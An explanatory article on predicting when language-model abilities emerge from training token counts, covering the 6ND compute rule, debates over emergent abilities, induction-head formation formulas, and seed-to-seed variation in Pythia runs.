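# Forecasting when AI capabilities appear from the amount of training data

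## How parameters, tokens and compute measure a training run

Forecasting capabilities from training data means using the amount of text a language model has processed to predict when it will first be able to do a task. The task could be three-digit addition, or something a developer would want to know about early, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon. Developers save copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals during training and can test any of them. Testing takes time and money, so they would like to know which checkpoints are worth testing. The number of word pieces (tokens) processed so far is an obvious basis for a forecast, since every training log contains it. The main alternatives are the model's size, the computation used to train it and its average prediction error.

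Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, called parameters, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The average error is the training loss. The model learns arithmetic and translation as by-products of learning to predict the next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, describes a second stage, post-training, in which the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

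### The 6ND rule

Three quantities describe the scale of a pretraining run. N is the number of parameters, which the developer fixes before training starts. D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how the three relate. To make a prediction at one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. So each token costs about 6N operations, and a whole run costs

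C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which are the figures on the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. Each token costs 6 × 8 billion = 48 billion operations. Multiplying by 15 trillion tokens gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for the run. The same sum for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.79 × 10²⁵, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. (A match that close probably means Meta used the same rule, so it confirms the arithmetic more than it confirms what the chips did.)

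The rule is an approximation for standard, dense models. It leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, which Kaplan and colleagues found to be small for the models they studied. Studies also differ in what they count as N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the later Chinchilla study counted them (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is usually the number of parameters active for each token.

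### Tokens and compute within a run and between runs

The parameter count N does not change within a single run, so compute is the token count multiplied by a constant, 6N. If an ability appears in the 8-billion-parameter run after 3 trillion tokens, it also appears after 1.44 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the way through the run. If the batch size (the number of text sequences per weight update) stays constant, the token count also determines the number of updates. Plotting the ability against compute instead of tokens changes only the labels on the horizontal axis, so a single run cannot show whether tokens or compute predicts the ability better.

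Only a comparison between runs can separate the two. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists 6ND estimates for a number of openly available models, and a few of them make the point:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
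| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

LFM-2.5 and SmolLM3 used the same amount of compute, but LFM-2.5 processed two and a half times as many tokens. The two Qwen3 models processed the same number of tokens, but the larger one used almost five times as much compute. If some ability appeared in both Qwen3 models at 10 trillion tokens, that would be evidence that token count predicts its appearance better than compute does. The Qwen3 pair is the fairer comparison because models from different developers differ in many ways besides size.

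*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, estimated how many tokens a model of each size should be trained on to get the lowest loss for the compute spent. For 10 billion parameters, two of its methods gave about 220 billion and 410 billion tokens. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model on more than 35 times the higher figure. This practice, called overtraining, makes sense for a developer who will run the model many times, because a small model is cheap to run. As a result, a model's size has recently become a poor guide to how much text it was trained on.

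A model's training recipe consists of its architecture, the mixture and cleaning of its data, and its training settings. A better recipe reaches the same ability with less compute. Researchers sometimes adjust for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain and calling the product effective compute. A contributor to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, guessed that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and thought better data explained much of the decline. Even if the decline is only twofold a year, a compute threshold measured on a two-year-old recipe would be four times too high.

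### Three meanings of "data quantity"

"More data" can mean three different things, and a forecast that works for one of them may fail for the others.

The plainest meaning is tokens processed, which is D. If the developer passes over the same text twice, D doubles.

A count of distinct data excludes repeats. The standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments made 250,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the model processed about 131 billion tokens. The dataset held only about 23 billion, so the model trained on each passage nearly six times on average. Kaplan and colleagues used D for the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens processed, so readers who compare token counts across papers need to check which quantity each paper reports.

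The last meaning is exposures, or how often the training text contains the particular fact, phrase or pattern that an ability depends on. Meta's mixture for Llama 3 was about 17% code, or roughly 2.6 trillion tokens of code in a 15-trillion-token run. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens with 5% code would be trained on less than a third as much code. Nobody should expect the two models to start writing working programs at the same point, even though their total token counts are identical.

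Filtering the training data can make the total token count almost useless as a warning that a model will acquire a particular kind of knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a project called Deep Ignorance, which removed text related to biological hazards from a pretraining corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remainder. These models did not acquire the knowledge that the filtering targeted.

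Adding a small amount of relevant data can also matter. Near the end of pretraining, Meta's researchers added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 24% on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and by 6.4% on competition problems (MATH), but the 405-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed. The effect of relevant examples therefore depends on the model's size as well as on their number.

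### Why forecasters began with model size

Early papers on sudden abilities hardly mention token counts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. The paper plots test scores against training compute and, in an appendix, against parameter count. It leaves out dataset size because many developers had used the same number of training examples for every model in a family, so a plot against tokens would have put each such family's points in a vertical line. Those families therefore couldn't show whether token count predicts when abilities appear.

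Parameter count was not an especially good predictor of when an ability would appear either. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 family rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA family at 68 billion. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, DeepMind's Gopher rose above chance at 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla at 70 billion, with about the same training compute. Wei and colleagues noted that no single measure captures scale and that better data might let an ability appear at a smaller scale.

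Forecasters ought to be modest, because even a model's developers can misjudge what scaling will achieve. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

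### How the choice of metric can create a jump

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets full marks with probability p⁵. Let p climb steadily during training:

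- at p = 0.5, the model scores 3%;
- at p = 0.8, it scores 33%;
- at p = 0.95, it scores 77%.

Progress on each token is gradual, but the score still seems to rise suddenly. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. With 20 questions, a model whose true score is 3% will get zero more than half the time, and the evaluator will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved gradually with model size rather than jumping. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the claimed cases of sudden jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, and found that more than 92% relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

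This argument is a strong one about graphs, but it matters less for forecasting than it first seems to. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks have a similar threshold for success. One bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and people often don't know how to break a task into smoothly improving parts until a model has already solved it. Much of what safety evaluators test is also pass-or-fail, such as whether a piece of attack code runs.

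Later work has also found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two standard benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the right answer and still saw sudden improvement. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

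*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a third view, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions, and that this general improvement looks like the arrival of many separate abilities. If that is right, test results depend partly on the prompt and on post-training, and a pretraining token count includes neither.

By late 2026, the "mirage" account had become a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported cases but not others, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. They also describe a hypothesis that would reconcile smooth loss with sudden abilities. A model may learn many small skills, each abruptly, but at different times because some are common in the training text and others rare. The jumps would look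 like a smooth curve when averaged together. If this is right, the number of exposures to a skill would strongly affect when the model learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious about forecasting as a whole, noting that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet say whether new prediction methods will help.

### What to ask of a predictor

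Forecasting when an ability will appear requires defining what counts as appearing. The emergence point is the update or token count at which a score first passes a threshold, and the evaluator has to choose both the score and the threshold in advance. In the five-token example, raising the threshold from 30% to 70% moves the emergence point much later in the run without any change in the model.

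Once the definition of emergence is fixed, the most important question is whether an ability still emerges at the same token count when other parts of training change. A developer can train a second model of a different size, change the recipe, or change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. If the ability appears after 3 trillion tokens in one run and 9 trillion in the next, the token count from one run is of little use for forecasting another.

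It also matters whether the developer can know a predictor's value before training. The parameter count, the planned token count and the resulting compute are all easy to know in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this as one reason compute appeals to regulators. It adds that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get gains from synthetic data and from letting models reason longer when answering. A developer can predict training loss beforehand but can measure it only once the run is under way. Exposures are harder to determine. The developer can search the corpus in advance, but must first decide which text is relevant, and for a complicated ability that decision may be the hardest part.

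Lead time is the amount of training left between a forecast's warning and the point where the capability emerges. According to Meta's model card, training the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.46 million GPU-hours, or about 97,000 per trillion tokens. On a cluster of 4,000 of these GPUs, a warning that came a trillion tokens early would give evaluators about one day.

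## Induction heads and the token count at which they form

Early in pretraining, language models abruptly gain the ability to continue a sequence that has begun to repeat. This happens when a component called an induction head forms. Because researchers understand how induction heads work and can detect them at any checkpoint, they have varied model size, batch size, context size (the length of each training sequence in tokens) and data separately to see which ones affect when induction heads form.

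### How two attention heads complete a pattern

If a text introduces "Maria Okafor" and "Maria" comes up again a page later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word. This pattern has the form A B … A, where B is the token to predict.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, holds a vector of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that key's position and the more information it copies from there.

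Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together:

1. At the first B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds information about A to B's vector.
2. When the second A arrives, an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any key showing A as the preceding token.
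3. B's key shows exactly that, because of step 1, so the induction head attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The induction head needs the previous-token head's output to compute the right keys, and heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. The mechanism works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training, because it does not depend on a stored table of common pairs. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also handled looser matches. During translation, one of these heads attended to the English word that corresponded to the next word in the French or German sentence.

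To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Random tokens make the test clean, since knowledge of English is no help in predicting them. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to whatever followed that token in the first copy. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to this correct position. For a string of n tokens,

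score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j. With n = 50, position 51 repeats the first token, so the correct target is position 2. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, because a few heads in their larger models found the right position and then lowered that token's probability.

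### The abrupt change in models with more than one layer

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training, including a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much earlier text helped each model predict the next token by comparing its loss at the 50th token of a passage with its loss at the 500th. Early in training, the gap was under 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Within a narrow window it rose to about 0.4 nats, which means the correct token was on average about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training in models of every size. Induction heads formed in the same window. They report that the window was 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general, and 1 to 3 billion for the small models trained for the study.

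The change was also large enough to show as a bump in the training loss, where an ability like arithmetic would barely register.

One-layer models never went through the change. To test whether the missing second layer was the reason, the team altered the architecture so that each key could mix in information from the preceding token, which is the previous-token head's job. With this alteration, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than before. This experiment matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head, not that the head's formation brought the ability about.

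The largest model used about a thousand times as much compute per token as the smallest, yet both changed over roughly the same range of training tokens. This suggests that token count predicts the timing of the change better than compute does.

But the study's design limits that conclusion. The team saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model, each at twice the training step of the one before, so they could have missed a twofold difference between model sizes. Every model in the series also processed the same number of tokens per update, roughly a million, for the first 2.15 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the number of tokens or the number of updates mattered.

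Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, report that earlier researchers treated 2 billion training tokens as significant in itself, because language models' predictions match human reading times best at about that point and less well afterwards. The evidence came from Pythia, a family of open models that share their batch and context sizes. When Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with other batch sizes, the best match came at very different token counts, near 64 million in some models. On most of the reading datasets, the best match still coincided with the formation of specialised attention heads.

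### What happens when batch size and context size vary

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula to predict the token count at which induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each, the first after 250,000 tokens. In one set of runs, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and held the context at 1,024 tokens. In another, they varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens and held the batch size at 16 sequences. In a third, they varied how many training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

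The researchers fitted three straight segments to each run's prefix-matching curve, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They took the first bend, where the rise begins, as the point at which induction heads emerged.

For six settings they trained three runs with different random seeds. Dates barely moved between seeds, but they moved a great deal between settings (the last column gives the formula derived below):

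| Batch size | Context size | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence | Tokens from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

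From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of updates falls by a factor of 25 and the number of tokens rises by a factor of 20, so neither is constant. Updates that use more tokens are more useful, but not in proportion to the extra tokens.

To get the formula, Aoyama and colleagues ran a regression on 35 models, six of them from Pythia, with the logarithm of the number of updates at emergence as the outcome. Batch size and context size were both strongly significant. Model size was the only term that was not (p = 0.97), so they dropped it and obtained

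U_PT = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000.

U_PT is the number of updates at emergence, B the batch size and C, in this formula, the context size. Each update processes B × C tokens, so multiplying both sides by B × C gives the token count at emergence:

N_PT = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The exponents show how far token count is from reliably predicting when induction heads form. Both would be 0 if induction heads always formed after a fixed number of tokens, and 1 if they always formed after a fixed number of updates. The fitted values lie in between. When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after about 55% more tokens but about 23% fewer updates.

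Take a small research run with a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024:

N_PT = 574,000 × 16^0.63 × 1,024^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens.

Now take Pythia's settings, a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048:

N_PT = 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 820 million tokens.

The second run needs about 18 times as many tokens as the first, but only about 390 updates, compared with 2,800 for the first. The formula does not include the subject of the text or the size of the model. A developer who saw induction heads form at 46 million tokens in a trial run, and expected the same in the full run, would test far too early. Putting the full run's batch and context sizes into the formula would give a much better estimate before training began.

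### How firm the formula is

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986, but the counts span a wide range, so the formula can correlate this well and still miss individual cases. In the table above, it is 37% too low for one setting and 34% too high for another. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula on four-fifths of the models and used it to predict the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in when induction heads emerged, depending on which models they held out. Errors of that size are tolerable for deciding when to start testing.

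Model size had no statistically significant effect, but that alone does not show that the effect is small. The models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, and the 95% confidence interval on the size term would allow the largest model to form induction heads up to about 1.9 times earlier or later than the smallest. That is a fairly tight limit, and it rules out anything like emergence at constant compute. However, every model above 350 million parameters in the regression came from Pythia, with one batch size and one context size. Nobody has yet checked whether billion-parameter models follow the formula when those settings change.

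The difference in token counts between settings also depends on what the evaluator measures. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the regression using the model's accuracy, meaning how often B is its most probable next token after A B … A. Accuracy improves a little later than attention does, and the exponents for tokens fall to about 0.41 for batch size and 0.20 for context size. With those values, the small run changes at about 150 million tokens and the Pythia-like run at about 950 million, a sixfold gap instead of an eighteenfold one. Model size is still not significant. The accuracy regression is probably better for an evaluator who cares about behaviour, since an induction head that does not yet change the model's answers is only an early sign.

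### Comparison with public checkpoints

The Pythia models are a natural choice for checking the formula, but they don't provide an independent test because six of them were among the models used to fit it. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, and all sizes share one tokenizer and one data order. The checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so there are no checkpoints between 1.07 billion and 2.1 billion tokens.

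Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, probed five sets of Pythia checkpoints, covering models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the models predicted a random string only 0.02 nats better the second time than the first. By the next checkpoint, this advantage had grown to 9.7 nats and the best prefix-matching score had risen from 0.02 to 0.93. All five sets showed this change between the same two checkpoints. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a jump in previous-token attention over the same interval in the two larger sizes, followed by induction in the same early window.

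The formula's 820 million tokens is a little before this gap opens. Different definitions of onset account for some of the mismatch:

| Study | Definition of onset | Date in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | First bend in the prefix-matching curve | 0.82 billion tokens (from the formula) |
| Howe | Advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text | Between 1.07 and 2.1 billion |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | First checkpoint with a score above a threshold | About 2 billion |

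The first bend marks the start of the rise, so it should come earliest. A 2-nat advantage, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable, comes later.

Batch size may explain the rest. Aoyama and colleagues noticed that the number of updates at emergence stops falling much once the batch passes 128 sequences. In the table of six settings, going from 128 to 512 sequences reduced it only from 970 to 810. The formula is a power law with no floor, so it predicts 390 updates for Pythia. If the true floor is near 800, Pythia should form induction heads after about 1.7 billion tokens (800 updates × 2.1 million tokens per update), which is inside the observed gap. This is a rough calculation from a handful of runs. If it holds, the token count at emergence grows almost in proportion to batch size in large runs, faster than the formula implies.

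The formula also underestimates the token count for Olsson and colleagues' small models. These models used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, or roughly 128 sequences per batch. The formula gives about 370 million tokens, but induction heads formed between 1 and 3 billion. The context was four times the longest one in the regression, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads because the right earlier token is harder to find. Olsson and colleagues also raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so early updates changed the weights less. The formula has no term for learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for every model they trained.

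The formula's largest error is for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Howe found that first-generation OLMo passed the 2-nat mark between 8 and 12 billion tokens. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that induction appeared in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo at about 10 billion tokens. That model processed about 2 million tokens per update, much like Pythia, so the formula would predict the change below 1 billion tokens, about a tenth of the observed count.

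Some other late dates in the literature come from sparse checkpoints. Xu's main comparison uses a strict standard, requiring three heads that each give the correct position at least 50 times the baseline attention. By that standard, Pythia 1B qualifies at about 6 billion tokens, OLMo at 23 billion and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, at 20 billion. But the comparison includes no Pythia checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate measurement in the same paper shows a head at 125 times the baseline by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed at any point before that. Developers can avoid this problem in their own runs by saving checkpoints more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a new 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100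 steps to watch the heads form.

Sparse checkpoints do not explain Howe's result for OLMo, because the model was still below the threshold at 8 billion tokens. OLMo and Pythia differ in corpus, tokenizer, architecture and training settings, and nobody has determined which of these differences caused the delay. A developer should therefore treat the formula as calibrated to particular training setups. There is better evidence that emergence depends on batch and context size, and hardly at all on model size, than there is for the value of T.

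### How much repetition the training text needs

The formula also assumes that induction heads will form. They form because copying from earlier in the passage helps predict the next token, so they may not form in a model trained on text where copying doesn't help.

Aoyama and colleagues first tested this by selecting natural passages with and without repeated pairs of tokens. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed in a billion tokens of training. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. The result was similar with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, where more than 95% of passages contained no repeated pair and attention to the correct position never exceeded chance.

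They then generated text with controlled repetition, using word-pair statistics from real web pages. The repetition is described by its frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Each of these tokens is an opportunity to copy, and reliability is the share of those opportunities in which copying would correctly predict the next token. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Two of the four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 2/4.

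Sixty models trained on different combinations showed a fairly sharp boundary. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when the reliability was 0.3 or more and failed to form at 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even when 90% of the controlled tokens were repeats. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378),

so rarer opportunities have to be more dependable. If one token in a hundred is a repeat, copying must be right about 89% of the time. Near the boundary other properties of the text mattered as well. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, fully synthetic text produced induction heads only if it had two features of natural language: a few very common words with many rare ones, and words that fall into categories with similar neighbours.

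A model trained on the wrong side of this boundary could train past any token count the formula gives and still not acquire the ability. Ordinary web text with a normal context size is on the right side, so every multi-layer model in Olsson and colleagues' study went through the change.

Even within ordinary text, some passages contribute much more to the formation of induction heads than others. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models on altered data. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating them made the heads form faster. Making the same changes to an equal number of random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were mostly highly repetitive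 text, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of gibberish.

If the evaluator uses a threshold, this is compatible with the finding that repetition changes the steepness of the rise but not its start. A score that climbs more slowly crosses any threshold later, even if it began to climb at the same time.

Chen and colleagues also found that influential samples were spread evenly through training, not clustered just before the change. Samples from much earlier or later in the run worked about as well when they moved them into the critical period. The score kept rising even when they blocked learning from 95% of the samples in that period. They conclude that the model accumulates useful examples steadily until the change occurs, and that repetitive text brings the change sooner because it contains more useful examples per token.

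## Variation between random seeds and forecasts from internal signals

Induction heads form after nearly the same number of tokens in runs that differ only in their random seed. The timing of other abilities varies more. In small models, the seed can affect when an ability appears, and sometimes whether it appears at all, so a token count from one run may not hold even for a repeat with a new seed. Some researchers have therefore tried to forecast from precursor signals, which are internal changes that a developer can measure during the run before the ability appears.

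### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

Developers rarely train the same large model twice, so they seldom learn how much the timing of a capability depends on chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine times each, giving ten runs per size with the originals. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and the make-up of their batches.

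The copies' accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved mostly after step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens). Their scores were similar except in two of the fifty runs, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. But copies with similar scores often answered individual questions differently. On two science tests, agreement between copies settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

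*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the same fifty runs one prompt at a time. The copying prompt is a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last token. A model has the ability if 9 is its most probable next token. If a run's final checkpoint passed, the team looked for the emergence point by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle, kept the half of the run that must contain the change, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

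All ten models passed at 160 million parameters, and all ten at 410 million. Some of the smaller ones never did. The models that succeeded did so at widely varying points in training, with the larger ones earlier on average. The ability arrived abruptly, between neighbouring checkpoints. (Ten successes out of ten are still weak evidence of reliability. A model size that succeeds only 74% of the time would produce them in one experiment out of twenty.)

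To find out what had changed inside the models, the team took each head's attention pattern from the first checkpoint that passed and imposed it on the same head in the preceding checkpoint, leaving the weights unchanged. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads at once recovered most of the missing performance. On the copying prompt, those heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already do the rest of the task, and only its attention patterns were wrong.

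This is good causal evidence about what held the ability back, but it can't be used for forecasting because the attention patterns come from a later checkpoint, which a developer wouldn't have when making the forecast.

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the timing is partly random. When they lengthened the input, small transformers stopped learning smoothly and instead made no progress for a long time before improving suddenly. With the longest inputs, the models learned nothing in 10,000 updates, but nudging their attention towards the right positions cut the wait to about 100 updates. Adding attention heads also helped, and the team suspects that each head searches for the pattern independently. If each head had the same small chance of finding it at every update, doubling the number of heads would halve the average wait. That would explain both the random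 timing and the advantage of larger models.

### Two-peaked outcomes

Copies of a model trained with different random seeds may fall into two groups by performance, with few in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, one group of copies had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the other had not.

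The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trained one model per size would probably see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend on the seed. No copy succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer, and most copies succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums.

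The results still clustered when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues objected to, therefore does not explain the two groups.

Repeating full pretraining 80 times would cost too much for a real language model, so the team used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With the half-billion-parameter model:

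- at 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero;
- at 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above;
- above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better.

Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so much of what the successful copies had learned was how to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned this consistently with 10% relevant data. More relevant data and a larger model therefore both raised the odds of success. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups.

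This makes one failed trial run weak evidence that an ability will not appear. If 30% of seeds succeed, a developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. However, Zhao and colleagues compared models only at the end of training, so their results concern whether an ability appears, not how many tokens of training it takes.

### Why model size seems to matter in some studies and not others

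The advantage of larger models seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which has no term for model size. Induction heads copy repeated strings, so one would expect the ability to copy them to appear when the heads form.

The heads may form at a consistent point in training, with the behaviour following later. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token heads in nine seeds of Pythia at four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged between steps 512 and 2,000 at every size, and a curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. Size had a small effect, with larger models starting somewhat earlier, improving more steeply and reaching higher peaks. In much the same set of runs, the timing of success on the copying prompt varied more widely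 than the timing of these heads, which are the first component of the copying mechanism.

But the difference between heads and behaviour can't be the full explanation, because Aoyama and colleagues also found no significant effect of size on accuracy or on the average rank the model gave the correct token.

How each team scored behaviour probably matters more. Aoyama and colleagues dated the start of the rise in an average over many tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues dated the moment when one token overtook all others on one prompt. Suppose the correct token's probability starts rising from zero at step 1,000 in three models, and the token ranks first once its probability reaches 0.5. A model that gains 0.5 per thousand steps reaches that threshold at step 2,000, one that gains 0.1 reaches it at step 6,000, and one that levels off at 0.4 never does. Trott found steeper rises and higher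 peaks in larger models, so a single-prompt test would show a large effect of model size even if every model began to improve at the same token count.

Baherwani and colleagues' appendix supports this explanation. The same model began passing different copying prompts at different points in training. All ten of the 410-million-parameter models passed the main prompt, but only seven passed every copying prompt in a larger set. Even the small models passed a simpler prompt early in training, one that requires completing a word that has already appeared in the passage.

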